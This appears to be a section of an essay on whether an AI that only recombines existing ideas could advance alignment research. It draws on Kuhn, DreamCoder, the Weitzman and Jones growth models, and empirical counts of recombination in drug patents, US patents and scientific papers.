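The historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn drew a related distinction in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Most research is normal science, which solves puzzles within a paradigm, a field's shared theories, methods and model solutions. Normal science "does not aim at novelties of fact or theory", but it turns up anomalies, which are results that scientists working within the paradigm did not expect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, scientists ignore anomalies or explain them away until troublesome ones accumulate and they lose confidence in the paradigm. The field may then adopt a new one. No rule compels that choice, and some of what the old paradigm explained can be lost.

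Kuhn's example of oxygen shows that a new paradigm can change how scientists divide up a subject, not just add a fact to it. In the 1770s Joseph Priestley collected the gas given off by heated red oxide of mercury. He decided that it was common air with less than the usual amount of phlogiston, a substance that chemists thought burning things released. Antoine Lavoisier worked with the same gas and concluded by 1777 that it was a distinct substance and one of the two main constituents of the atmosphere, which Priestley never accepted.

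Cohen classes AI's achievements as normal science. In 1967 Benoît Mandelbrot asked how long the coast of Britain is, noticed that the answer depends on the length of the ruler, and went on to develop fractal geometry. Cohen predicts that a language model trained on everything written before 1966 would not have been curious about the question. This may be right, but Cohen offers no experiment. Part of the argument is that companies design chatbots to answer questions, which is a product decision and doesn't show a limit of recombination. Mandelbrot's question is also a combination of ordinary words and concepts.

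A recombining system could clearly do normal science. It could also propose a new paradigm if it had access to the anomalies and could revise the field's assumptions. Getting other scientists to accept the proposal is a separate problem. The proposal need not be on the scale of Einstein's, because Kuhn allowed for small revolutions that affect only one specialty.

### Making new blocks out of old ones

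The case against any hard limit is that new concepts are compressed combinations of existing ones. Someone combines known parts, finds the result useful, names it, and then uses it as a single part. Repeating this many times can produce ideas that nobody could have reached from the original parts in one step.

*The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (Arthur and Polak, 2004) tested recombination on logic circuits. The program started with one component, a NAND gate, which outputs 0 only when both of its inputs are 1. At each step it wired together between 2 and 12 existing circuits at random. It kept the result as a new component if it met a need on a preset list better than any earlier circuit, or equally well with fewer gates. With a list chosen to help build adders, the program produced a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers within 64,000 steps. More than $10^{177{,}554}$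 different functions have that circuit's number of inputs and outputs, so a blind search had no realistic chance of finding it.

The program depended heavily on its intermediate goals. When Arthur and Polak removed just one, the full adder, which adds two bits and a carry, the program failed to build even a 2-bit adder in a million steps. It also did worse when they replaced the intermediate goals with random functions of the same size. Repeated recombination therefore needs some way to recognise a useful half-finished idea, and here people provided it by writing the list of intermediate goals.

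DreamCoder needed less guidance because it chose which pieces of code to name. Ellis and colleagues gave it numerical examples of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities, along with arithmetic and basic list operations but no concept of a vector. After eight rounds it had learned 93% of them. It first built vector algebra, then a general inverse-square pattern that it used for both Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electrostatic force. This is good evidence that recombination plus naming can produce concepts that were not in the starting set, but weaker evidence about discovery, because the examples came from physics crib sheets and people had already worked out which quantities belonged together.

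### A test for "more than recombination"

Any test has to fix the building blocks before anyone sees the new idea. As *Towards a Formal Creativity Theory* (2024) points out, people can tell transformation from well-prepared exploration only by fixing a starting point. The test also needs a rule for when a combination deserves to count as a block. DreamCoder's rule, in the form given by *Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?* (2026), is to minimise a total description length:

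$$L(\text{library}) + \sum_i L(\text{program}_i \mid \text{library})$$

Adding a concept makes the library longer and the programs that use it shorter. The concept is worth adding if the total length falls. As a rough example, suppose an idea takes 32 symbols to spell out and ten solutions use it. Writing it in full each time takes 320 symbols. Defining it once and using a one-symbol name in each solution takes 42.

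Applied to research, the test would go like this:

1. Choose a date and list the concepts that the field had by then.
2. Explain the new idea using only those concepts. If a sentence or two is enough for an expert of the time, the idea is a recombination. If the explanation has to include an observation that nobody had made, the idea also rests on a new phenomenon.
3. If the explanation is long, give the idea a name and see how much shorter the solutions to other problems become. If the total saving exceeds the cost of the definition, the idea is a new building block at that level of detail. Otherwise it is just complicated.

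Kekulé's ring probably fails this test, because "a chain of carbon atoms whose ends join" is a short phrase made of concepts that chemists already had. The altered parallel postulate fails too. Both opened up new fields, so an AI that never passed the test could still start a scientific revolution. DreamCoder's inverse-square pattern is a better candidate for passing, if the test is applied relative to the list operations DreamCoder started with, because the pattern is built on a layer of vector algebra and is used in more than one law.

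The list in step 1 will always be incomplete. Kuhn argued that scientists learn their trade from worked examples and often can't state the rules they follow, so some of what an expert knew at the chosen date was never written down. Step 3 also can't be done until other people have tried to use the idea, which could take years for a concept that an AI proposes today.

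## How far can progress run on recombination, according to growth theory?

In the best-known growth models where every new idea is a combination of old ones, the economy doesn't run out of combinations to try. In Martin Weitzman's 1998 model, there are soon more combinations than the economy has the resources to test, so the testing budget determines the rate of progress. In Charles Jones's model, which first appeared in 2021, better ideas get harder to find, but progress stays steady as long as the list of things to combine keeps growing and researchers can search all the combinations. Neither model is about AI, but they are useful here because they distinguish a shortage of ideas from a shortage of capacity to test them.

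### Weitzman's pairs

*Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) compares research to a plant-breeding station that creates new varieties by cross-pollinating existing ones. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on the website New Things Under the Sun, recounts another of Weitzman's examples, Thomas Edison's search for a light-bulb filament. Edison tried combining thousands of materials with the rest of the bulb until one worked. The bulb then became a component of later inventions such as desk lamps and headlights.

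In the simplest version of the model, researchers combine ideas two at a time. From $A$ ideas they can form

$$\frac{A(A-1)}{2}$$

pairs. Ten ideas give 45 pairs and 100 ideas give 4,950, so ten times as many ideas give 110 times as many pairs. The number of pairs grows this fast because each new idea can pair with every idea already in stock. The 11th idea adds 10 pairs, and the 101st adds 100.

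Suppose that researchers can test every pair of ideas and that 1% of pairs work. An initial 100 ideas form 4,950 pairs, which yield 49 new ideas, for a total of 149. Those 149 ideas form 6,076 untried pairs, which yield 61 more ideas. According to the essay, growth looks roughly exponential for the first few rounds and then explodes. After five rounds there are more than 1.6 million untried pairs, and after six there are more than 150 million.

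In *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019) found the same pattern in a random process where groups of existing items sometimes produce a new one and items occasionally disappear. The number of items hardly grows for a long time and then shoots up. Unlike an actual economy, their model has no limit on how many combinations can be tried. Economic growth over the past century has been fairly steady, so something must prevent such an explosion.

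### Why the number of pairs stops mattering

Weitzman's answer is that testing costs money. Suppose there are $H$ untried pairs and a research budget of $R$, so that researchers spend $R/H$ on each pair. A pair turns into a useful idea with probability $\pi(R/H)$. As Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, set out the model, this probability is zero if researchers spend nothing, and it rises with spending, but never faster than in proportion. The number of new useful ideas is the number of pairs times the chance that each succeeds. When pairs become very plentiful, this approaches a limit:

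$$H \, \pi\!\left(\frac{R}{H}\right) \to \pi'(0) \, R \quad \text{as } H \to \infty$$

Here $\pi'(0)$ is the success probability gained per unit of spending when spending per pair is close to zero. $H$ does not appear on the right-hand side, so once there are far more pairs than the budget can cover, the number of ideas depends only on the budget and the yield per unit of spending.

For example, take a budget of 1,000 researcher-days, and suppose that a pair which gets $r$ days succeeds with probability $r/(r+10)$. (This formula is only an illustration.)

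| Ideas in stock | Pairs to test | Days per pair | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 22 | 31 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 0.2 | 98 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 0.002 | 100 |

Increasing the stock of ideas from 10 to 100 triples the expected number of successes, but increasing it from 100 to 1,000 adds only 2%, even though there are about a hundred times as many pairs. With 100 ideas, doubling the budget raises the expected number of successes from 98 to 192.

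In the full model, useful ideas raise output, and a fixed share of output pays for research. More ideas therefore lead to a proportionally larger research budget, which funds proportionally more ideas, and the economy settles at a constant growth rate. The essay gives a rough estimate of when the budget becomes the limit. If each test costs \$1 million, the entire 2020 US output of \$21 trillion could pay for 21 million tests a year. That is enough to test the 1.6 million pairs in the fifth round many times over, but only a fraction of those in the sixth.

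If alignment research works like this, an AI that can only recombine existing knowledge will not run out of ideas. But proposing more combinations will not help much unless the AI also makes them easier to test or is good at picking the ones that work.

The steady growth depends on success not getting harder. The essay reports that in Weitzman's analysis, growth can stop if success does get harder, and becomes infinite if combining gets easier fast enough. Tsur and Zemel let society choose its research budget instead of fixing it as a share of output, and found another way for progress to stop. In their model, an economy keeps growing only if the long-run return on capital exceeds the rate at which people discount the future and the economy starts with enough capital. An economy that starts with too little eventually stagnates, while many combinations remain that nobody finds worth funding.

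### Jones's recipes

In Weitzman's model, an idea is either useful or useless. But the light bulb was valuable mainly because it was better than a candle, not because it gave people a second useful source of light. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) therefore assigns each idea a quality and measures progress by the best idea found so far.

Jones calls ideas recipes and their parts ingredients. Each of $N$ ingredients is either in a recipe or not, so there are $K = 2^N$ possible recipes, counting the empty one. Most will be bad. According to Jones, the economist George Akerlof once responded to this kind of arithmetic by asking whether most combinations weren't like chicken ice cream. In the model, the quality of each recipe is a random draw from a fixed distribution. Let $Z_K$ be the quality of the best of $K$ recipes, and $\bar F(x)$ the probability that a random recipe has quality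 $x$ or better. Jones's main theorem is that for any $m \ge 0$,

$$\lim_{K \to \infty} P\big(K \, \bar F(Z_K) \ge m\big) = e^{-m}$$

The theorem assumes that the draws are independent and come from the same continuous distribution, and that $\bar F$ is strictly decreasing over the range of possible qualities. The proof starts from the probability that the best of $K$ recipes is no better than $x$. This is $(1 - \bar F(x))^K$, because all $K$ recipes must be no better than $x$. If $x$ is the quality at which $\bar F(x) = m/K$, the probability is $(1 - m/K)^K$, which tends to $e^{-m}$ as $K$ grows.

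After $K$ recipes, the chance that the next one beats the best so far is about $1/K$, whatever the distribution. Jones compares this to weather records. After $n$ days of readings, the chance that the next day is the hottest yet is about $1/n$, as long as the climate isn't changing and each day is independent of the others. The theorem doesn't give the size of the records, which depends on how quickly very good recipes become scarce.

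The easiest case to work out is the exponential distribution, where $\bar F(x) = e^{-x}$ and the average recipe has quality 1. The expected best of $K$ draws is then $1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{K}$, or about $\ln K + 0.58$.

| Ingredients | Possible recipes | Expected quality of the best |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 7.5 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 14.4 |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 28.3 |

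Doubling the number of ingredients squares the number of possible recipes but makes the best one only about twice as good. The number of recipes grows exponentially with the number of ingredients, $N$, but recipes also become exponentially rarer as their quality rises, so the quality of the best recipe ends up roughly proportional to $N$. If $N$ grows by 2% a year, the quality of the best recipe eventually does too. If instead the number of *recipes* tested grows by 2% a year, the quality of the best one rises by about 0.02 a year, a constant amount and so a shrinking percentage.

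### How rare are very good ideas?

Other distributions give quite different futures. Jones works out how fast the best of $K$ draws grows for several of them, and what happens when researchers test every recipe and the number of ingredients grows exponentially:

| Distribution of quality | The best of $K$ grows like | Progress when ingredients grow exponentially |
|---|---|---|
| Gompertz (very thin tail) | $\ln \ln K$ | constant amounts, so the growth rate falls |
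| Normal | $\sqrt{\ln K}$ | exponential, at half the growth rate of ingredients |
| Exponential | $\ln K$ | exponential, at the growth rate of ingredients |
| Lognormal | $e^{\sqrt{\ln K}}$ | faster than exponential |
| Pareto (fat tail) | $K^{1/\beta}$ | explosive |

A distribution has a fat tail if extreme values are not that unusual, as with city sizes. In the Pareto row, a larger $\beta$ means a thinner tail.

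Jones uses patents as evidence of which distribution is realistic. With a thin tail, a typical record is only slightly better than the one before, so steady growth requires a rising number of records each year. With a Pareto tail and an exponentially growing number of tests, each record is a large improvement, and a constant number per year is enough. American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of the years 1915, 1950 and 1985, which seemed to favour the Pareto version. But in 2019 they received 186,000, or 390,000 including foreign inventors. Counts of "breakthrough" patents, which differ from earlier patents and resemble later ones, rose more than twentyfold over about a century.

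This evidence modestly supports thin tails. Changes in patent law may mean that a patent today represents a smaller advance than one in 1950, and breakthrough patenting was fairly flat from 1950 to 1980. These are also averages across an economy, so they are little evidence of whether a young field like alignment has a few enormously valuable ideas still undiscovered.

### A fixed list of ingredients has a ceiling

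In Jones's model, the number of ingredients grows. If it stayed fixed at $N$, there would be only $2^N$ recipes, and the best one couldn't improve once researchers had tested them all. This follows easily from the model, though it is not one of Jones's own results. With ten ingredients and exponentially distributed quality, progress stops at a quality of about 7.5 on average. Adding one ingredient doubles the number of recipes and raises this ceiling by $\ln 2$, or about 0.7.

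The ceiling may be too far away to matter. At one test per second, testing every possible recipe from 40 ingredients would take about 35,000 years. A computer that tested a million recipes per second would finish in 13 days, but with 100 ingredients it would need about $4 \times 10^{16}$ years. So the ceiling is a practical limit mainly in fields with few ingredients or very fast tests.

The ceiling also depends on how Jones counts recipes. By his count, the single NAND gate that Arthur and Polak's program started from allows only two recipes, one with it and one without. The program still built an 8-bit adder, because it could repeat parts, wire them together in different ways and reuse its results as new parts. Jones also notes that if new ideas can serve as ingredients in this way, the number of potential combinations is effectively infinite. The ceiling therefore applies to a fixed list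 of parts that people can only include or leave out, and doesn't show that recombination in general must run out.

### Ten times more testing adds 2.3

Now suppose that researchers can test only $T$ recipes, far fewer than the $2^N$ that exist. This, too, is a derivation from the model. In the exponential case the expected best is

$$\ln T + 0.58$$

and ten times more testing adds $\ln 10$, or about 2.3. A thousand tests give an expected best of 7.5, ten thousand give 9.8, a million give 14.4 and a billion give 21.3. A millionfold increase in testing, from a thousand to a billion, doesn't quite triple the result.

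$N$ does not appear in this formula, so new ingredients add nothing when there are already more recipes than anyone can test. This result follows directly from the assumption that all recipes are draws from the same distribution, which means that recipes with a new ingredient are no better on average than the rest. Someone who thinks alignment needs a missing concept believes that recipes containing it would be much better than any made without it. Jones's result seems to support the view that recombination is enough in any field where testing is the limit, but it can't settle this disagreement because the model assumes that no new ingredient has such an effect.

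The returns to testing also depend heavily on the tail of the quality distribution. If quality follows a normal distribution, going from a thousand tests to ten thousand raises the expected best from about 3.2 to 3.9 standard deviations above the mean. If it follows a Pareto distribution with $\beta = 2$, the same increase roughly triples the best result. Brute-force search would therefore work very well under the Pareto distribution but poorly under the normal one.

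### The two models don't fit together

Weitzman and Jones both get steady growth, but for incompatible reasons. In Weitzman's model, testing is expensive, and steady growth requires that the yield per unit of spending not fall. In Jones's model, the distribution of idea quality has thin tails, so better ideas get rapidly harder to find, and steady growth requires the number of recipes researchers test to grow faster than exponentially. The essay on psychohistory points out that progress slows down if testing is expensive and better ideas also get harder to find. With thin tails, even an exponentially growing research budget isn't enough to keep growth steady.

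Jones considers whether anyone could evaluate so many recipes, and replies that perhaps only the good ones take time. Researchers can dismiss a bad one, such as chicken ice cream, immediately. Chess grandmasters face a vast number of possible lines of play, yet they often find the move that computers searching billions of moves per second judge best. In one version of the model, the number of record-breaking ideas per researcher stays constant, so each researcher would need to spend time on only a fixed number of them. Jones also quotes the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who thought useless combinations never enter an inventor's mind.

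Experts in a mature field can plausibly discard bad ideas at a glance, but this moves the difficulty from testing to judgement. Chess grandmasters have played thousands of games that ended in a clear win, loss or draw, and their intuition comes from that feedback. Nobody can filter ideas this way where the bad ones look as good as the good ones. Just 266 ingredients allow about $10^{80}$ recipes, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, so anyone who finds the best recipes must leave nearly all of them unexamined. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2018), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, extend this line of models to AI that predicts which combinations are promising.

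### Related recipes and unreliable tests

Both derivations above treat recipes as independent draws, but real ideas that share most of their parts usually perform about equally well. Jones leaves correlated recipes to later work and expects the results to hold if the correlation fades quickly as recipes become less alike.

Correlation between recipes reduces the value of testing many of them. If recipes came in families of 100 that were practically identical, a million tests would amount to only 10,000 independent ones, and the expected best would be 9.8 instead of 14.4. But correlation also allows intelligent search, because a partial success indicates where to look next, as it did in Arthur and Polak's program. If recipes were truly independent, testing one would give no information about the others, and neither people nor AI could do better than trying them at random.

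The models also assume that researchers learn the true quality of whatever they test. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, drop this assumption in a model of drug discovery. A cheap test, such as one on cells in a dish, ranks the candidate drugs, and a later, more expensive test shows which ones are good. They measure the cheap test's accuracy by the correlation between its scores and the true outcomes. Over much of the range they examined, raising this correlation by 0.1 increased the success rate of the chosen candidates more than screening ten times as many did. When the correlation was very low, screening thousands of times more candidates barely helped.

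Improving the test can help as much as screening ten times as many candidates. If scores and true quality both follow a bell curve and have correlation $\rho$, the expected true quality of the top-scoring candidate is $\rho$ times its expected score, with both measured in standard deviations above the mean. The top score among 1,000 candidates averages 3.24, so with $\rho = 0.5$ that candidate's true quality averages 1.62. Screening 10,000 candidates raises this to about 1.93, and keeping the 1,000 candidates but improving the test to $\rho = 0.6$ raises it to 1.94.

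In the drug industry, combinatorial chemistry, which makes large numbers of molecules by joining standard parts in different ways, raised the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could produce in a year perhaps 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s. Yet the inflation-adjusted cost of research per new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. Scannell and Bosley hypothesize that laboratory models of disease became less accurate on average because researchers stopped needing the good ones once they had led to cures, though other causes surely contributed. The episode shows that a huge increase in the supply of combinations can coincide with falling productivity. In alignment, the same problem would be most severe for hard-to-check work, meaning research whose quality no test, proof or human reviewer can reliably establish.

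### Where new ingredients come from

In Jones's full model, $N$ counts the ingredients whose recipes researchers have already evaluated, and it grows according to

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = \alpha R^{\lambda} N^{\phi}, \qquad \lambda > 0, \; \phi < 1$$

where $R$ is now the number of researchers, $\lambda$ allows for duplicated effort, and $\phi$ allows earlier work to make later work easier or harder. If the number of researchers grows at rate $n$, the number of ingredients eventually grows at rate $\lambda n / (1 - \phi)$. Steady exponential progress thus depends on a research workforce that never stops growing. With a constant workforce, ingredients would still accumulate, but at a percentage rate that falls towards zero.

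The equation describes how quickly researchers work through ingredients, but not how anyone comes up with new ones. It would be the same whether new ingredients were old recipes under a new name, physical discoveries or entirely new concepts. This is the model's biggest gap for the argument over AI, which depends on the difference between these.

Olsson (2000), in *Knowledge as a Set in Idea Space*, gives new ingredients a larger role, which brings his model much closer to the sceptics' view of AI. In this model, ideas are points in a space, and ordinary research creates new ones as convex combinations of old ones, the same weighted averages that define the convex hull. Eventually the known ideas form a convex set, where everything between any two known ideas is also known. Ordinary research then has no opportunities left, and only a paradigm shift can save research from diminishing returns.

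However, the exhaustion follows almost directly from defining combination as averaging. A printing press isn't an average of a wine press and a pot of ink. In Weitzman's model, a successful pair becomes a new idea that can be combined with others, so the supply of pairs never runs out. Growth theory therefore can't show whether recombination has a limit without first assuming what combining two ideas produces.

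Olsson's *Technological Opportunity and Growth* (2005) softens the earlier result by treating technological opportunity as a resource that research can use up in the short run but that radical innovations and accidental discoveries renew in the long run. Combinations may also stay untried for commercial reasons well before they run out. In Olsson and Frey's *Entrepreneurship as Recombinant Growth* (2001), combining ideas costs more the further apart they are, so entrepreneurs profit most from combining ideas that are close together. This focus on close combinations has a downside. In *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), distant combinations succeed less often but are worth more when they do, because they can open up new lines of research.

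These are assumptions about distance and value, not measurements. In *Innovation through Recombination*, Teng (2025) criticizes growth theorists for using combination mostly as a metaphor, and instead counts combinations in the chemical structure of drugs.

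## How much of past invention was recombination?

Most past invention was recombination, according to the researchers who have tried to count. But they count different things, and the share of inventions that introduce a new building block is a poor measure of how much those building blocks matter.

### Anti-allergic drugs

Teng's study of drugs has the clearest definition of a building block, because chemists already divide molecules into standard parts. A small-molecule drug has a carbon backbone with functional groups attached. These groups are clusters of atoms that largely determine how the molecule behaves in the body. The painkiller acetaminophen, for example, has a ring of carbon atoms and two functional groups. Teng studied 13,786 anti-allergic drugs that 310 firms patented between 1990 and 2010, most of which never reached the market, and used a standard algorithm to identify 1,044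 different functional groups in them.

| Type of drug | What it contains | Share of new drugs | Patent's market value, compared with a refinement | Later citations, compared with a refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | A group that no earlier anti-allergic drug had | 13% | +183% | +290% |
| Combination across firms | Known groups, at least one of them new to the firm | 44% | +95% | +197% |
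| Combination within a firm | Groups the firm had already used, in a new mix | 35% | +73% | +123% |
| Refinement | A mix the firm had already used | 8% | | |

Combinations therefore make up 79% of the drugs. The share falls to 65% if only mixes new to the whole market count, because some firms used mixes that a rival had already patented. The 13% for novel drugs may also overstate the use of new building blocks, since a group counts as new even if chemists had used it for years in other kinds of drugs. Over the two decades, the novel share fell from 20% to 8% and the combination share rose from 68% to 82%, while the number of new drugs stayed at roughly 650 a year.

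The value figures come from stock-market reactions to the patents and from citations in later patents, and they apply only to drugs that entered clinical trials. Among drugs that did not, Teng found no systematic difference between the types. The premium therefore reflects the value of a new group that has proved useful, not the average value of looking for one. The margins of error are also wide, so the ranking of novel drugs above combinations is less certain than the ranking of both above refinements.

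Even if the premium is accurate, it doesn't make novel drugs the main source of value. If all four types reached trials equally often, multiplying each type's share by its relative market value would give novel drugs about 19% of the total. But this leaves out the value of later drugs that reuse the new group.

### What a new ingredient adds in Teng's model

Teng's growth model includes this later use. A firm has $i$ ingredients (functional groups) and $n$ products. A successful combination adds a product. A successful search for something new adds a product and an ingredient. The firm is worth

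$$V(i, n) = a(i) + \frac{\pi}{r + \mu} \, n$$

where $\pi$ is the yearly profit per product, $r$ is the interest rate and $\mu$ is the yearly rate at which rivals displace a product. A combination is worth $\pi/(r+\mu)$. A new ingredient is worth the same plus $a(i+1) - a(i)$, the value of the future products that it makes easier to invent. With Teng's values of 2% for $r$ and about 10% for $\mu$, a product that earns 1 a year is worth 8.3, and the extra ingredient adds nearly 6 on average. Ingredients are valuable because they lower the cost of further research. In the calibrated model, doubling a firm's ingredients cuts the cost of producing combinations at a given rate by 63%, and the cost of finding new ingredients by 32%.

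The size of the premium isn't an independent finding, because Teng calibrated the model to match the value gap in the drug data. In this version, an ingredient counts as "new" if it is new to the firm. A fuller version separates out ingredients that are new to the whole market, and makes them harder to find as the stock of known ingredients, $I$, grows. The chance that a firm's new ingredient is also new to the market is $(1+I)^{-6}$, which falls from about 29% at the start to 1.6% when $I$ reaches 1.

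When Teng then removes recombination from the model, growth falls by more than 80% immediately and to zero in the long run. Both results follow closely from the model's set-up, so they are not strong evidence for recombination. The immediate fall is large because about 80% of new products in the model are recombinations, and Teng measures growth by how often new products displace old ones, so a product with a new ingredient counts no more than any other. The long-run result follows from the formula above, which makes new ingredients vanishingly rare.

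With recombination allowed, the supply of new ingredients still runs out, but growth falls only slightly and then levels off. This is the more relevant result for an AI that can only recombine, and it is encouraging. However, the cost of combining depends on how many ingredients a firm has, not on how many combinations people have already tried. Combinations therefore can't run out, unlike the fixed list of ingredients in Jones's model.

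### Two centuries of US patents

Youn, Strumsky and colleagues did a similar count for US patents from 1790 to 2010 in *Invention as a combinatorial process* (2015). Their building blocks are the technology codes that patent examiners use to describe what is new about an invention. There are about 161,000 codes, and some are very specific. For example, code 505/160 covers superconductors that work above 30 kelvin and are used for measuring or testing.

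Of all the patents, 77% have at least two codes. Nearly half of nineteenth-century patents had only one, compared with about 12% at the end of the period. Youn and colleagues also counted how many distinct sets of codes, $C$, had appeared by the time the office had granted $P$ patents, and found that

$$\Delta C \approx 0.6 \, \Delta P$$

About 60% of patents had a set of codes that no earlier patent had, and the other 40% reused an existing set. This ratio barely changed in almost two hundred years, but new codes appeared much more slowly after about 1870. Since then, invention has consisted almost entirely of combining or refining technologies that already had a code. Combinations show no sign of running out, since 161,000 codes form about 13 billion pairs, before counting larger sets.

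The slowdown in new codes is probably real but exaggerated. According to Youn and colleagues, patents had used about 150,000 codes by the late nineteenth century. Taken literally, that figure means inventors had introduced more than 90% of the technologies in the classification before the first aeroplane flew. It is probably this high partly because the patent office applies each new code to every earlier patent that fits. A code created in 1980 can therefore first appear in the data in 1880, which makes early inventors look more original and later ones less so.

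Other work on US patents also finds that new technologies are rare, but it does not find that new combinations appear at a constant rate. *Identifying the sources of technological novelty in the process of invention* (Strumsky and Lobo, 2015) divides patents into four types and finds that reuse of existing technologies has recently overtaken recombination as the main source of novelty. *Inventing modern invention* (2024) argues that industrial research laboratories caused a sharp rise in the novelty of American inventions. If so, how people organise research affects how much of it is new, and a long-run average may hide this effect.

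### Unusual combinations in science

For scientific papers, the best-known study is Uzzi and colleagues' *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (2013). It covers 17.9 million papers and uses journals as the building blocks. If a paper cites one article in a chemistry journal and another in a biology journal, it combines those two journals. To find out which pairs are unusual, the researchers shuffled the citations between papers at random many times, keeping the number of citations to and from each paper the same. Each pair of journals then gets a score

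$$z = \frac{\text{observed count} - \text{average count after shuffling}}{\text{standard deviation after shuffling}}$$

A negative score means that papers cite the two journals together less often than expected by chance. In 1980 the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* scored about +22 with *Experientia* and about −18 with *Life Sciences*.

Science turned out to be very conventional. Fewer than 4% of papers in the 1980s and 1990s had a negative median score, and only 41% had negative scores for even their most unusual tenth of pairs. Uzzi and colleagues then calculated how often papers became "hits", meaning that they were in the top 5% for citations after eight years:

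| Hits per 100 papers | Median score in the upper half | Median score in the lower half |
|---|---|---|
| Most unusual tenth of pairs scores below zero | 9.11 | 5.33 |
| Most unusual tenth of pairs scores above zero | 5.82 | 2.05 |

The most successful papers were mostly conventional but included a few unusual combinations. This pattern held in earlier decades and across 243 fields. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) notes that later researchers validated the method on other databases without replicating it exactly.

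But citations measure attention, and a paper that connects two fields can attract attention from both. *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) therefore used a different measure of success on 41 million papers from 1965 to 2024. Its disruption index is high when later researchers cite a paper instead of the work it built on. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.96, in the top 1%, while the 2001 draft of the human genome scores slightly below zero. Papers with more unusual combinations tended to be less disruptive, across fields, periods and team sizes. Disruptive papers tended to be on the same topic as the earlier work they displaced. Watson and Crick's paper, for example, replaced a triple-helix model that Linus Pauling and Robert Corey had published the same year.

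This is good evidence against the idea that breakthroughs mainly come from combining distant fields, but not against recombination itself. Li and colleagues accept that all creative thinking involves some recombination. Watson and Crick's DNA model used the same sugars, phosphates and bases as Pauling and Corey's, but arranged them correctly.

Journals are also very large building blocks. *Measuring the Novelty of Biomedical Papers* (2026) criticises citation-based measures for missing finer-grained knowledge, and counting journal pairs cannot detect a new concept at all. Some newer studies look for new concepts directly. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) counts a paper as introducing a new object if it contains a noun phrase that no earlier paper used and at least one other paper later reuses. *Beyond Pairwise Distance* (2026) finds that new noun phrases and new combinations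 of phrases are particularly good at distinguishing Nobel Prize-winning papers from other high-quality work. This fits the view that new building blocks are unusually valuable, though a new phrase may only be a new name for an old idea.

### Share and value

The percentages from these studies can't be averaged into one figure for how much of invention is recombination, because each depends on the size of the building blocks, as the verdict on the printing press did. Teng mentions that chemists can find new functional groups by combining old ones, so even a new group may be a recombination.

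New building blocks can be important even when few inventions introduce them. Suppose a field produces 100 inventions, and only one introduces a new block, which 40 of the others use. New blocks have a share of just 1%, but without that block the field would lose 41 inventions, or at least have to make them some other way. None of the counts above measures this kind of dependence. Stock-market value also leaves out much of it, because investors value a firm for what it will earn itself, not for what its rivals will build.

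The counts also don't show which recombinations later became building blocks themselves, because they classify an invention by what went into it. For example, Youn and colleagues describe the polymerase chain reaction, the standard method for copying DNA, as a combination of existing abilities to control cycles of heating and cooling and to isolate short pieces of DNA. Biologists have since used it in a vast amount of other work.

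### What this suggests for a young field

None of these studies covers alignment research, so applying their findings to it is an inference. Alignment has a short record and few settled building blocks, and the most worrying pattern in the studies is that new building blocks made up a larger share of invention early on. In the first decades of the nineteenth century, almost every US patent introduced a new technology code, and the share of anti-allergic drugs that were novel was more than twice as high in 1990 as in 2010. If alignment is at a similar stage, averages from mature fields will understate how often it needs new building blocks.

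The earliest entries in any record look original because there is nothing earlier to compare them with. Early American inventors were partly rushing to patent technologies that already existed, and Teng's database has limited coverage before 1985. A count of alignment papers would have the same problem. The first alignment paper on backdoors would seem to introduce a new building block, although the concept came from computer security. So would the first one on safety cases, which came from industries such as nuclear power.

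A young field can therefore get many of its new building blocks by importing them, which a system that only recombines could do if it had read widely enough. Similarly, Teng found that firms with few functional groups of their own relied more on groups that other firms had pioneered, while firms with many mostly recombined what they had. Li and colleagues' results suggest a limit to importing, since distant ideas tend to extend a field's dominant approach rather than replace it. If the dominant approach to alignment is wrong, importing more ideas may not fix it.

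A small need for new blocks could add up over several advances. As a rough illustration using the drug figures, suppose that solving an alignment problem takes five successive advances, each with an independent 13% chance of needing a new block. The probability that recombination alone is enough for all five is then $0.87^5$, or about 50%. With the 1990 figure of 20% the probability is 33%, and with the 2010 figure of 8% it is 66%. These probabilities may be too low, because Teng counted drugs that contained a new group, even though some combination of old groups might have worked just as well.

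## What do economic models say about an AI that fills gaps between known results?

Even an AI that could only fill gaps between known results would change what human researchers work on, and several economists have modelled how. In their models, a moderately good gap-filling AI can make people less ambitious, while a very good one makes them more ambitious. The models assume that AI cannot go beyond what is known, which is hard to defend as a general rule given the AI results of 2026.

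### Questions on a line

Most of this work starts from *A Quest for Knowledge* (Carnehl and Schneider, 2022; published in *Econometrica* in 2025). In its model, every question is a point on a line, its answer is a number, and similar questions have similar answers. The answer varies randomly along the line, following Brownian motion, so over a distance $d$ it changes by a normally distributed amount with mean 0 and variance $d$. Carnehl and Schneider give the example of proteins, which tend to fold into similar shapes when their sequences are similar, so each structure that biologists work out makes similar proteins' structures easier to guess.

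A discovery *deepens* knowledge if it answers a question between two known ones, and *expands* knowledge if it answers a question beyond the outermost known one, the frontier. In a gap, the best guess lies on the straight line between the two known answers. Past the frontier, it is simply the last known answer. If $d$ is the distance to the nearest known answer and $X$ is the length of the gap, the variance of the true answer around the best guess is

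$$\sigma^2 = \frac{d(X-d)}{X} \ \text{ in a gap}, \qquad \sigma^2 = d \ \text{ past the frontier}$$

Midway across a gap of 4 steps, the variance is $2 \times 2 / 4 = 1$. Two steps past the frontier, it is 2. Both questions are two steps from the nearest known answer, but the one in the gap has a known answer on each side, which halves the variance.

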